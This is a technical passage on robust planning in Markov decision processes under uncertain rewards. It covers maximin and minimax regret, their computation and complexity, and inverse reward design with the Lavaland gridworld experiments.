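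A planner that has to pick a single route takes Shortcut, which has a largest regret of 12. If the planner can randomise, taking Shortcut with probability p and Detour otherwise, its regret is 12p under A, 3(1 − p) under B and 16(1 − p) under C. The largest of these is minimised at p = 4/7, where the regrets under A and C are both 48/7, or about 6.86, because a higher p increases the regret under A and a lower p increases it under C. Stay has more regret than Detour under every candidate, so including it in the mix can't reduce the largest regret. Randomising lowers the largest regret from 12 to about 6.86. Like the maximin guarantee, this figure is an average over the random choice.

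With two options, only the range of the difference between their values matters. Shortcut's advantage over Detour lies between −12 and 16. In general, if an option's advantage lies between −a and b, with a and b both positive, the planner takes it with probability b/(a + b), and the largest regret is ab/(a + b). If the range excludes zero, one option is better under every candidate reward function, so there is no reason to randomise. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern in deciding whether to treat people when hidden factors limit the data to an interval for the treatment's effect. A decision maker who can't randomise should treat if the two ends of the interval add up to more than zero. By the same rule, the robot would take Shortcut, because −12 and 16 add up to 4.

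### When maximin and minimax regret agree

Suppose the best achievable value is the same number v under every candidate. The largest regret of a policy f is then

max over r ∈ R of (v − r·f) = v − min over r ∈ R of r·f

Since v is fixed, a policy minimises the left-hand side exactly when it maximises the worst-case value. Maximin and minimax regret therefore select the same policies. In the terrain example from the previous section, where the robot may cross only one of two terrains, the best value is 3 under both candidates. The fair coin flip has a worst-case value of 1 and a largest regret of 2, and it is optimal by both rules.

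With a finite list, the planner can always make every candidate's best value 0 by subtracting candidate i's best value, Vᵢ, from its scores. In an endless process, this means subtracting (1 − γ)Vᵢ from the reward at every step. A maximin policy for the shifted rewards is then a minimax-regret policy for the original ones. Any maximin method for lists, including the double-oracle method, can therefore compute minimax regret too.

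### Reward sets described by constraints

For a polytope Cr ≤ d, the same shift is still correct but no longer makes the problem easy. Under maximin, duality turns the search for a policy's worst candidate into a few extra constraints. Under minimax regret, the search maximises V(r) − r·f, where V(r) is the best achievable value under r. This expression is convex in r, not linear, so its maximum is at a corner of the polytope. There are usually too many corners to list, and a search that moves between neighbouring corners while regret increases may stop at a local maximum.

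Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding a minimax-regret policy for a polytope of rewards is NP-hard, as Regan and Boutilier report. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every instance unless P = NP, but many practical instances are much easier.

Regan and Boutilier gave an exact method in 2009 that generates constraints as it needs them. It keeps a short list of candidates, each with its best achievable value, and repeats two steps:

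1. The master problem is the linear program for a finite list, applied to the candidates found so far. It gives a policy f and a value δ. Since the list leaves out most of the reward set, δ is a lower bound on the true minimax regret.
2. The subproblem finds the witness reward of f, the candidate in the whole set under which f has its largest regret. That regret is an upper bound. If it equals δ, f is optimal. Otherwise the witness reward joins the list.

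In the robot example, suppose the list starts with only candidate C. The master problem selects Shortcut, with δ = 0. The subproblem finds witness reward A, under which Shortcut has a regret of 12. With A and C on the list, the master problem selects the 4/7 mixture, with δ = 6.86. The mixture's regret under B is 1.29, so its regret doesn't exceed 6.86 under any candidate, and the method stops.

The subproblem is the expensive step because it contains the product r·g, where the reward r and the comparison policy g are both unknown. Regan and Boutilier remove the product by using the fact that for any fixed reward some optimal policy never randomises. They represent g by a variable I(s, a) for each state-action pair, equal to 1 if g takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. Each state's value must then equal the value of the action selected there. One can express this by the constraint

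V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − I(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of a plus the discounted value of what follows, and M is a number large enough to switch the constraint off for actions that g does not take. The result is a mixed-integer program, that is, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can handle such programs exactly, but the time can grow steeply with the number of whole-number variables. In the 2009 tests, exact computation was feasible only for small MDPs. On problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the gap between the two bounds shrank quickly in the first few rounds, so stopping early still gave a useful answer.

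For larger problems, an approximate method lets the variables I(s, a) take fractional values, which makes the subproblem an ordinary linear program. The resulting values V(s) are wrong because they can include a fraction of M. The reward r still belongs to the reward set, so the method keeps r, discards the values, and solves the MDP for r to find its true best value. In tests, the approximate minimax regret differed from the exact figure by well under 10% on average, and the error in the largest regret did not grow with the number of states. In a resource-allocation problem with 900 state-action pairs, each computation took less than 3 seconds.

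The approximate subproblem may miss the worst candidate, so the method may stop with a δ below the policy's true largest regret. Solving the exact subproblem once for the final policy gives that policy's true largest regret, which can be used as a guarantee even if a better policy exists.

### Nondominated policies

The comparison policy g in the subproblem is always optimal for the reward it comes with, so it is a nondominated policy. If the planner already has a complete list of the nondominated policies, it can go through them one at a time. For each g on the list, it solves a small linear program for the reward that gives g the greatest advantage over f:

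maximise r·(g − f) subject to Cr ≤ d

The largest of these advantages is the largest regret of f, and finding it requires no integer variables. Alternatively, the planner can apply duality to each small program and combine them with f ∈ F in a single linear program. When Regan and Boutilier compared these methods in 2010 on problems with 3 to 7 states, the single program became slow with more than about 1,000 nondominated policies. Using the small programs as the subproblem took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version.

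The planner must first find the nondominated policies, which Regan and Boutilier do with an algorithm called πWitness. It starts with a policy that is optimal for an arbitrary reward in the set. For each policy f on its list and each state-action pair (s, a), it considers a variation that takes action a once in state s and then follows f. A linear program searches for a reward under which this variation beats every policy on the list. If there is one, the algorithm solves the MDP for that reward, adds the optimal policy to the list, and continues. The list is complete when no such reward exists for any variation of any listed policy.

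If the list is incomplete, this test always finds a policy to add. An incomplete list contains no optimal policy for some reward r. By the standard theory of policy improvement, some single change of action improves the list's best policy under r, and the changed policy does better under r than every policy on the list.

In the robot example, the patch adds w to Shortcut's score, where w lies between −15 and 13, so Shortcut is worth 5 + w. At the starting point, w = 13, the list contains only Shortcut. The variation that takes Detour instead has its greatest advantage at w = −15, so Detour joins the list. Stay never beats both, so the list is complete, with Detour optimal for w below −3 and Shortcut optimal above.

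Each step of πWitness takes polynomial time, and the number of steps is proportional to the number of nondominated policies. Computing minimax regret therefore takes polynomial time for any class of problems with a polynomial number of such policies. In the 2010 tests, the number of nondominated policies depended mainly on how many independent quantities described the reward. The table gives averages over 20 random MDPs with 64 states.

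| Unknown quantities in the reward | Nondominated policies | Time for πWitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no variables, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from 3.5 to 11.3. A reward built from a few shared feature weights is therefore much easier to handle than one with a separate interval for every state and action.

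A partial list of policies is often enough. Suppose that for every candidate reward, some policy on the list comes within ε of the best achievable value. Regan and Boutilier prove that planning with this list understates the minimax regret by at most ε, and that the resulting policy's largest regret is at most 2ε above the minimum. In problems with 256 states and 6 unknown quantities, 500 policies brought the relative error below 2%. Finding those policies took under two hours, but this is done only once, and each later minimax-regret computation took less than half a second.

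Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found a faster way to build the complete list of nondominated policies. The rewards for which a given policy is optimal form a polytope, and these polytopes tile the reward set. Their algorithm computes the faces of one polytope, steps across each face, solves the MDP there, and repeats until it finds no new polytopes. Because it doesn't compare each new policy with all the earlier ones through a growing linear program, its running time is only linear in the number of nondominated policies, though that number can still be enormous. In their experiments, it was orders of magnitude faster than πWitness.

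When the reward set is a finite list, a planner that uses nondominated policies has to include policies that are optimal for weighted averages of the listed rewards, as well as for the rewards themselves. In the terrain example, suppose the robot can also take a route that crosses both terrains. The best route is still X alone under r₁ and Y alone under r₂, but crossing both is optimal for the average of the two rewards. Crossing both is also the minimax-regret policy, with a regret of 1 under each reward. Mixing the other two routes gives a maximum regret of 2 at best.

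### Planning one stage at a time

All these methods compute regret for the whole run. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, instead breaks regret into contributions from single actions. The original version is for costs and a goal that ends the run. For discounted rewards, with V*(s) as the best value achievable from state s onwards, the equations become

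reg(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) [ gap(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) reg(s′) ]

gap(s, a) = V*(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) V*(s′)

The gap is the value lost by taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Summing the discounted gaps over a run cancels the V* terms for the intermediate states, leaving V* at the start minus the rewards collected. The average of this difference is the policy's regret. This regret Bellman equation is exact for a single candidate reward.

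With several candidates, working backwards with the worst candidate at each stage can overstate the regret, because the adversary can again switch candidates along the way. Suppose the robot reaches terrain X first and Y second, and may go around either for a score of 0. The gaps for crossing are:

| Candidate | Gap for crossing X | Gap for crossing Y | Regret of crossing both |
|---|---|---|---|
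| r₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An adversary that can choose a new reward function at every stage picks r₂ at X and r₁ at Y, for a total of 2, which is twice the true maximum regret. The method still selects the right policy here because going around a terrain has a worst gap of 3, but it may not do so in general.

Rigter and colleagues reduce the error by making the adversary keep the same candidate for n steps. The planner then chooses a plan for those n steps instead of a single action. With n = 2, the terrain example gives the correct regret of 1. Doubling n never makes the bound on the regret worse, but finding each n-step plan requires solving a mixed-integer program whose size grows with the number of states reachable in n steps. For n = 1, if only rewards are uncertain, the error is at most (d + 2v)H, where d is the largest difference between candidates in the reward of one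 action, v is the largest difference between them in the best value from any state, and H is the expected number of steps. In the terrain example, this limit is (4 + 6) × 2 = 20, and the actual error is 1.

The 2020 paper also claimed that the one-step version is exact when the uncertain quantities at different state-action pairs vary independently. In a correction included in the thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), Rigter acknowledges an error concerning independent uncertainties. The error does not affect the experiments or the results for dependent uncertainties.

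The difficulty arises even with a single uncertain reward. Suppose a robot can go right for a certain reward of 10, or go left into a room where one action gives 0 and another gives an unknown amount x between 0 and 10. Going left and taking the action that gives 0 has a regret of 10 for every x. This regret is the sum of two gaps, 10 − x for going left and x for the action in the room. The first is largest when x = 0 and the second when x = 10, so an adversary that chooses x afresh at each stage makes the regret appear to be 20. Independent rewards don't produce independent gaps, because the gap at one state depends on the best way to continue, and therefore on rewards elsewhere.

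If the uncertainty is independent, planning one stage at a time works for worst-case value but not for minimax regret. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément and Si, 2024) shows that, for worst-case value with uncertain transitions, independent uncertainty is in general the only kind that allows planning one stage at a time.

### Sampling complete models

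A planner can also draw a sample from the reward set and treat it as a finite list. If only the rewards are uncertain, the linear program at the start of this section applies to that list. Its optimal value is at most the true minimax regret, because the sample leaves candidates out. Uniform draws from a box with many intervals almost never land near a corner, where the largest regrets are, so it is better to sample the corners.

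That linear program no longer works if the transition probabilities also differ between the sampled models. The same policy then has different occupancy frequencies in each model, and requiring them all to come from the same action probabilities is not a linear constraint. *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) formulates this problem with constraints that multiply action probabilities by values. For deterministic policies, every action probability is 0 or 1, so linear constraints can replace each product exactly. For randomised policies, the paper rewrites each product as a difference of two squares and approximates the squares with straight-line segments.

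These programs quickly become too large, so Ahmed and colleagues also propose two substitutes for regret that are easier to compute. Cumulative expected myopic regret compares each action's immediate reward with the best immediate reward in the same state. This can be badly misleading. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while another gives 0 but guarantees a reward of 10 later. The myopic regrets are 0 and 1, but the true regrets are 9 and 0. The other substitute, one-step regret, accepts any policy that the planner can't improve by changing it at a single time step.

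In the 2017 tests on inventory control and disaster rescue, policies chosen with the substitutes had lower maximum regret than those from the direct approximation, and one-step regret did best. The myopic measure did less well in later comparisons. In 2026, Lutz and colleagues found that on a rescue problem with 32 states and 12 possible layouts, the best deterministic policy had a maximum regret of 0.34, compared with 0.87 for the policy chosen by cumulative myopic regret.

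### Which assumptions make the problem hard

Lutz and colleagues prove that computing a minimax-regret deterministic policy over a finite list of models is NP-hard. They reduce 3-SAT to this problem. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause has three conditions and at least one must hold. They build an MDP with one state per variable and two actions, "true" and "false", so a deterministic policy is an assignment. Each clause gives one model, in which the process goes to a rewarding state as soon as the policy's choice for some variable satisfies the clause, and otherwise moves on to the next variable. A policy has zero regret in every model exactly when its assignment satisfies every clause.

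The candidate models in this proof differ in their transitions, and that alone makes the problem hard. A randomised policy has zero regret only if it satisfies every clause however its random choices turn out, so any of those outcomes is a satisfying assignment. The problem therefore remains hard when randomised policies are allowed.

Ruling out randomisation is also enough by itself to make the problem NP-hard, even when the transitions are known and there are only two candidate rewards. Suppose a robot visits n states in a fixed order and turns left or right in each. At state i, one candidate gives a reward of aᵢ for turning left and the other gives aᵢ for turning right, with the rewards scaled to cancel the discount. The regret under the first candidate is the sum of the aᵢ at the states where the robot turned right, and the regret under the second is the sum of the rest. A deterministic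 policy that minimises the larger sum splits the numbers as evenly as possible, and deciding whether a perfectly even split exists is a standard NP-hard problem. If the robot can randomise, it can toss a fair coin at every state, and its regret is then half the total under both candidates.

Maximin is tractable when uncertain transitions vary independently at each state-action pair, but Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that minimax regret stays hard under the same assumption, even for randomised policies that depend only on the current state. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment (NP-hard) and as deciding whether it has none (coNP-hard). Even finding the largest regret of a given policy is coNP-hard. The policy and the best alternative to it may rely on the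 same uncertain transitions, so an adversary has to weigh the harm to the policy against the harm to the alternative instead of simply making each transition as bad as possible.

| What is uncertain | Policies allowed | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, from a finite list | Randomised | Linear programs | – |
| Reward, from a finite list | Deterministic | NP-hard | The planner can't mix policies |
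| Reward, from a polytope | Randomised | NP-hard | The polytope can have too many corners |
| Transitions, from a finite list of models | Deterministic or randomised | NP-hard | One policy has different frequencies in each model |
| Transitions, independent at each state-action pair | Randomised | NP-hard and coNP-hard | The policy and its best alternative share uncertain transitions |

The outlook is fairly encouraging when only the reward is uncertain. The planner should allow randomised policies if it can, and describe the reward with either a few unknown quantities or a list of candidate reward functions of moderate length.

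When the policy must be deterministic, exact search can still succeed on moderate problems. The search of Lutz and colleagues gradually restricts which actions the policy may take in each state. For each partial restriction, it solves every model separately and computes the most value lost in any model because of the restriction. Every policy that obeys the restriction has a maximum regret at least this large, so the search abandons the branch if the loss is no lower than the lowest maximum regret found so far. On 13 test problems, with a limit of five minutes on a laptop, the search found a policy and proved it optimal on nine, compared with three for an earlier mixed-integer formulation.

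### Preparing more than one policy

Sometimes the planner has to prepare its plans before it learns which candidate is right, but learns this shortly before it has to act. Lutz and colleagues give the example of a rescue team that trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area and sees the real one on arrival. Preparing a plan for every layout may be impractical, so they look for the best set of k policies. For each model, they take the regret of the best policy in the set, and they minimise the largest of these regrets. Their search decides which models should share a policy and what each group's policy should be.

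In all the test problems, adding the second policy gave the largest improvement. On a small grid with seven possible arrangements of holes in the ice, the best single deterministic policy had a regret of 1.00, and two policies reduced it to zero. Engelen and colleagues found the same pattern when transition probabilities varied continuously. In a model of data-centre cooling, the estimated maximum regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 2.82 with three.

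When rewards are uncertain, a planner never needs to prepare more plans than there are nondominated policies, because a set containing all of those policies has zero regret. The robot has two nondominated policies, Detour and Shortcut. If somebody will tell it what the patch is worth before it sets off, it can prepare both and does not need to randomise.

Engelen and colleagues also let the planner choose among its policies by trying them and comparing the returns. This works for uncertain transitions, but it works for uncertain rewards only if the planner can observe the rewards it earns, which it usually can't.

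### Sensitivity to units

One objection to minimax regret is that it compares losses under different candidates as if they were in the same unit. Dividing all of C's scores by 10 leaves the robot's preferences under C unchanged, but it lowers Detour's regret under C from 16 to 1.6. Detour's largest regret is then 3, under candidate B. Setting 12p = 3(1 − p) gives p = 0.2, so the probability of Shortcut falls from 0.57 to 0.20. As with maximin, observed choices can't show which of these probabilities is right.

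The objection is correct, but it applies to the other rules too, because any rule that accepts a loss under one candidate reward function for a gain under another depends on how their units compare. After the same change, the mean score of Shortcut is −1.07 and that of Detour is 1.4, so the planner that maximises expected value switches from Shortcut to Detour. The maximin planner starts to take Shortcut with probability 0.13.

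The candidates often determine this rate. All three of the robot's candidates assign the same reward to familiar ground, so Detour scores 2 under each of them. Dividing C's scores by 10 would make Detour worth 0.2 under C, and the candidates would no longer match on familiar ground. When candidates share known feature weights and differ only in the weights of unfamiliar features, the shared weights fix the unit. The objection is much stronger when the candidates come from different people or from separately trained reward models, because they may then have nothing in common that fixes the unit.

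One remedy is to rescale every candidate so that its best and worst routes are 1 apart. The robot then takes Shortcut with probability 0.47, and dividing C's scores by 10 has no effect. However, the result depends on Stay, which sets the bottom of the scale under B and C although no planner would choose it. Removing Stay changes the probability to 0.5. Rescaling also gives equal influence to a candidate under which the options hardly differ and one under which they differ enormously.

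### Dependence on options that are not chosen

Suppose the robot discovers a fourth route that scores 12 under A and −20 under both B and C. The best achievable value under A rises from 2 to 12, which adds 10 to the regret of every other route under A.

| Route | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 12 | 5 | 18 | 18 |
| Detour | 10 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
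| Shortcut | 22 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| New route | 0 | 25 | 38 | 38 |

Adding the new route changes the minimax-regret choice among single routes from Shortcut to Detour, even though neither of those routes has changed. If the planner randomises, the probability of Shortcut falls from 0.57 to 0.21, although the new route still has probability zero. Under maximin the robot still takes Detour, and under expected value it still takes Shortcut.

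*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) makes the dependence explicit by including the menu of available acts in its notation for each act's regret. A defender of minimax regret can reply that the new route is relevant because it shows how much is at stake under A. A robot that took the shortcut across a harmful patch gave up 12 before the discovery and gives up 22 now. If the aim is to limit how much better the robot could have done, the planner should respond to this increase. The reply is convincing when somebody will judge the decision by what was possible, but weaker when the only concern is what happens to the robot, since its prospects on the two old routes have not changed.

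An extra option changes the regrets of the others only if it is better than all of them under at least one candidate reward function. Removing Stay, for example, leaves every other regret in the original table unchanged. Rigter and colleagues use this to speed up their planner. They delete every action that no optimal policy for any sampled model uses, which leaves the best achievable values unchanged.

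In an MDP, the menu is the set F of everything the robot can do, so the dynamics fix most of it, but the designer still decides which actions go into the model. If the robot must never take the fourth route, perhaps because it is illegal, the designer should remove it before computing the best values. Otherwise the planner measures regret against a route that was never available.

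## Inverse reward design: worst-case planning over a posterior

Maximin and minimax regret both require a set of reward functions, but often the planner has only the one its designer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) showed how to derive a posterior over many reward functions from that one. The planner treats the written function as a proxy and infers which true reward functions could have led the designer to choose it. It then draws samples from this posterior and picks the behaviour whose lowest reward across the samples is highest.

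### What a proxy reward is evidence of

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer expects only dirt and grass, tests the robot on maps with those two terrains, and adjusts the rewards until it behaves well. The designer then deploys the robot somewhere with lava. Its reward function returns some number for lava, but nobody chose that number with lava in mind. Any other number would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the designer had no reason to correct it.

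Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their inference on the assumption that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to more true reward in the training environment, the one the designer had in mind. They compare this to how people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that others are not, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

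The model uses linear feature weights. Let φ(ξ) be the feature totals of a trajectory ξ, which is the path the robot takes, so that the trajectory earns w·φ(ξ) under weights w. A robot that plans with the proxy weights w̃ in the training environment produces expected feature totals φ̃. (The designer is assumed to think of the robot as slightly noisy, following each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)).) If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is

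P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 every proxy is equally likely, and for large β the designer almost always writes one of the best. Z(w) is the same exponential summed over every proxy the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a prior P(w), Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

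Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one across grass and one along a longer dirt path whose extra length gives a reward of −1. The true reward for crossing the grass is either −3 or −0.5, with equal prior probabilities. The designer can choose a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it across the grass, and chooses the dirt proxy. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88 if the grass reward is −3, and e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e^(−0.5)) = 0.38 if it is −0.5. The posterior probability that the grass reward is −3 is therefore 0.88/(0.88 + 0.38) = 0.70. With β = 5, it is 0.93.

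The unknown patch in the three-route example does not appear in the training map, so its weight changes neither φ̃ nor any term of Z(w). The likelihood is the same for every patch weight, so the posterior for that weight equals the prior. Candidates A (patch harmful), B (neutral) and C (valuable) agree about familiar ground, so each keeps its prior probability of one third. This is true even if the designer's proxy gives the patch a weight of zero, as B does. A robot that took the proxy literally would expect 5 from Shortcut and cross the patch.

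### The normalising constant

In the grass example, all the information comes from Z(w). The dirt path is worth −1 whichever cost is right, so exp(β w·φ̃) is the same for both candidates, and without Z(w) their probabilities would stay at 0.5. Dividing by Z(w) compares the path's value with what the designer could have got from the other proxy.

Z(w) also prevents the inference from favouring candidates that rate everything highly. If one candidate adds 20 to the value of every route, both exp(β w·φ̃) and every term of Z(w) grow by a factor of e^(20β), and the factors cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that shifting all the features by a constant vector leaves the posterior unchanged. This is right for inference, but the posterior therefore contains no information about where zero lies, which causes problems when the planner looks for the worst case.

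Computing Z(w) exactly is usually impossible because the designer could have written any of infinitely many weight vectors, and each contributes a term that requires solving a planning problem. The 2017 paper tries two approximations.

One is to sample a finite set of proxies, solve the planning problem for each to get feature totals φ₁, …, φ_N, and add up the terms:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

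Here φ_w comes from planning with w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including this extra term helped, probably because no proxy should do much better than w for a designer whose true weights are w. Leaving the term out can therefore make Z(w) far too small and w look far too plausible.

The other approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) ≈ ( Σ_ξ exp(w·φ(ξ)) )^β

This gives the posterior of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In effect, the robot computes how it would have behaved in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by the designer, and infers the reward from them. In the grass example with β = 5, the probability that the penalty for grass is 3 is 0.99 under this approximation and 0.93 under the exact formula, because five noisy demonstrations of the dirt path are stronger evidence than one careful choice of proxy.

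### Planning for the worst sample

Averaging over the posterior would waste most of this work. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that, as a practical matter, planning for the expected reward would not differ much from optimising the literal proxy. The mean weight on lava is just its prior mean, so the robot may still drive straight through. The planner therefore draws weights w₁, …, wₙ from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. The trajectory-wide version of this rule is

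max over ξ of [ min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ) ]

This is maximin over a finite list, and the linear program for such lists applies. The per-step version takes the minimum separately at each state s_t along the path:

max over ξ of Σₜ [ min over i of wᵢ·φ(s_t) ]

The per-step version in effect replaces the samples with the smallest box that contains them. This makes it the more conservative of the two, and in the two-terrain example it would avoid the path that crosses both terrains.

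Before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planners on two of their test problems, and the per-step version did substantially better. They suggest that this is a side effect of using a limited number of samples. Suppose the posterior gives a 5% probability to a bad weight for some terrain. Then 100 independent samples include at least one bad weight with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If there are two such terrains with independent weights, a single sample is bad for both with probability 0.25%, and 100 samples include such a sample with probability only 22%. The per-step rule requires only one bad sample for each terrain, while the trajectory-wide rule requires a single sample that is bad for both to account for the full danger of a path across them. Including such a sample with 99.4% probability would take about 2,050 samples. For three terrains, the probability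 with 100 samples falls to about 1%.

The same problem can arise with only one dangerous terrain, because other weights also vary between samples. Suppose the robot can reach a target through lava or around it, and has two samples:

| Sample | Lava | Target | Extra distance | Total through lava | Total around lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 12 | −1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | −1 | 5 | 4 |

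Under the trajectory-wide rule, the worst case is 5 through the lava and 4 around it, so the robot goes through. Sample 1 penalises lava, but its target weight is so high that the sample never gives the worst case. The per-step rule combines the lowest lava weight with the lowest target weight, which gives −1 through the lava and 4 around it, so the robot goes around.

The per-step version plans against combinations of weights that may be extremely improbable, such as the 0.25% event above, or that the posterior rules out altogether. Its better score in 2017 doesn't show that it estimates the worst case better, because the measure counted contact with lava and did not penalize excess caution.

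### More samples make the robot more cautious

Under a worst-case rule, drawing more samples changes the objective, whereas it normally only makes a calculation more accurate. Each new sample can lower the minimum reward but never raise it, so the robot becomes more cautious as the number of samples grows.

In the three-route example, the robot takes Shortcut only if w, the value that the patch adds, is at least −3 in every sample. If the posterior for w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, the probability that w is below −3 is 2.3%.

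| Samples | Probability that the robot takes Shortcut |
|---|---|
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | about one in 10 billion |

The evidence about the patch is the same in every row. With a normal posterior the worst case has no limit, so with enough samples the robot would refuse to cross, however large the finite benefit. The number of samples therefore determines how cautious the robot is, although it looks like a technical parameter. On average, a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the posterior lies below the worst of n samples, so drawing 100 samples protects against roughly all but the worst 1% of the posterior. The rules in the next section let the designer choose that fraction directly.

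The justification for worst-case planning is also less rigorous than the formulas suggest. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell conceded that, for all the robot knows, the unknown terrain could equally be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. He defended risk aversion as a convenient stand-in for prior knowledge that failures can be far worse than windfalls are good. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that giving the prior heavier tails would not help if the tails were symmetric, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the lower tail should be heavy. If a designer could write such a prior, planning for the expected reward might already avoid the lava. Planning for the worst sample spares the designer from specifying how bad failures could be, but the worst case the robot considers then depends on how many samples are drawn.

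### Three ways to fix the zero

Hadfield-Menell also told AXRP that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that it took a long time to find out why. The posterior can't determine the constant in each reward function, so every sample contained an arbitrary one. The planner's worst case was therefore mostly the sample with the lowest constant, regardless of what that sample implied about lava. The fix was to choose a reference point c, a vector of feature totals to which every sample must assign the same reward, and to score each trajectory by w·φ(ξ) − w·c.

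The choice of reference point can determine which action the robot takes. If the reference point is the feature vector of an available action, that action scores 0 under every sample, so its worst case is 0. Under the trajectory-wide rule, the robot then takes that action unless an alternative scores above 0 under every sample. With Detour as the reference point, Shortcut scores −12, 3 and 16 under A, B and C, so the robot takes Detour. With Shortcut as the reference point, Detour scores 12, −3 and −16, so the robot takes Shortcut.

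Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points:

- **The initial state.** Its features become the zero vector, so a robot that is very uncertain about everything else tries to stay where it is.
- **The training feature counts.** The reference is φ̃, the feature totals that the proxy produced in training. An uncertain robot tries to reproduce the mix of features it would have had there.
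- **The log normalising constant.** Instead of a fixed feature vector, each sample wᵢ gets its own offset, cᵢ = log Σ_ξ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)). A trajectory's score is then the logarithm of the probability that a noisy robot with weights wᵢ would follow it.

In the three-route example, the initial state corresponds to Stay. Detour beats Stay under every candidate, so the robot moves and takes Detour. Using the training feature counts instead also leads to Detour. They involve only familiar ground, where the candidates agree, so subtracting their value lowers every score by the same amount.

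Using the log normalising constant cᵢ as the reference point gives a different answer. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is close to the largest exponent, so cᵢ is close to the value of the best route under candidate i. Subtracting cᵢ from a route's value leaves approximately the negative of its regret, so the worst-case planner is in effect a minimax-regret planner. For candidates A, B and C, the offsets are 2.13, 5.05 and 18.00, and the best route values are 2, 5 and 18. A robot that must pick one route takes Shortcut. A robot that can randomise takes Shortcut with probability 0.567, compared with 0.571 under exact minimax regret.

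The training feature counts did best in the 2017 comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the training and test maps being similar, so that the robot could usually still find a path like those in training, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. The lava table above suggests another reason. Paths in training also ended at a target, so subtracting their value removes most of the disagreement about what a target is worth. With the target's value subtracted from both rows, the path through lava scores −6 and 0, the path around it scores −1 and −1, and even the trajectory-wide rule chooses the path around the lava. The initial state contains no target, so using it as the reference does not remove that disagreement.

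Syed and Schapire's apprentice also used feature totals as a reference, but it worked in the same environment as its expert, so it could always do at least as well as the expert. The robot is in a new environment, where it may be unable to match the training totals, so it has no such guarantee. The reference point still determines what the robot falls back on when it is uncertain about the reward. The designer has to supply it, because the uncertainty itself doesn't determine what the fallback should be. If the fallback is dangerous in the new environment, the worst-case rule will steer the robot towards it.

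### The Lavaland experiments

The 2017 tests used a gridworld called Lavaland, in which the robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. A random generator produced the layouts, favouring maps where neighbouring cells match.

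There were four conditions, which differ in what the robot can observe and in how the designer's reward goes wrong:

| Condition | What the robot observes | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | No training map contains lava, so its weight is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Three terrain indicators from each of two sensors | The sensors agree in training, but lava looks like grass to one and like a target to the other |
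| Raw observations | 50 noisy numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain | A linear reward fitted to dirt, grass and target gives arbitrary values on lava |
| Classifier features | The output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target | The classifier has to assign lava to one of the three known terrains |

The experimenters drew the proxy at random in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. In the other two conditions, the intended rewards were 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The experimenters fitted a linear regression to 1,000 sampled examples of the three known terrains for the raw-observation condition, and used the intended rewards directly as weights on the classifier's outputs for the other.

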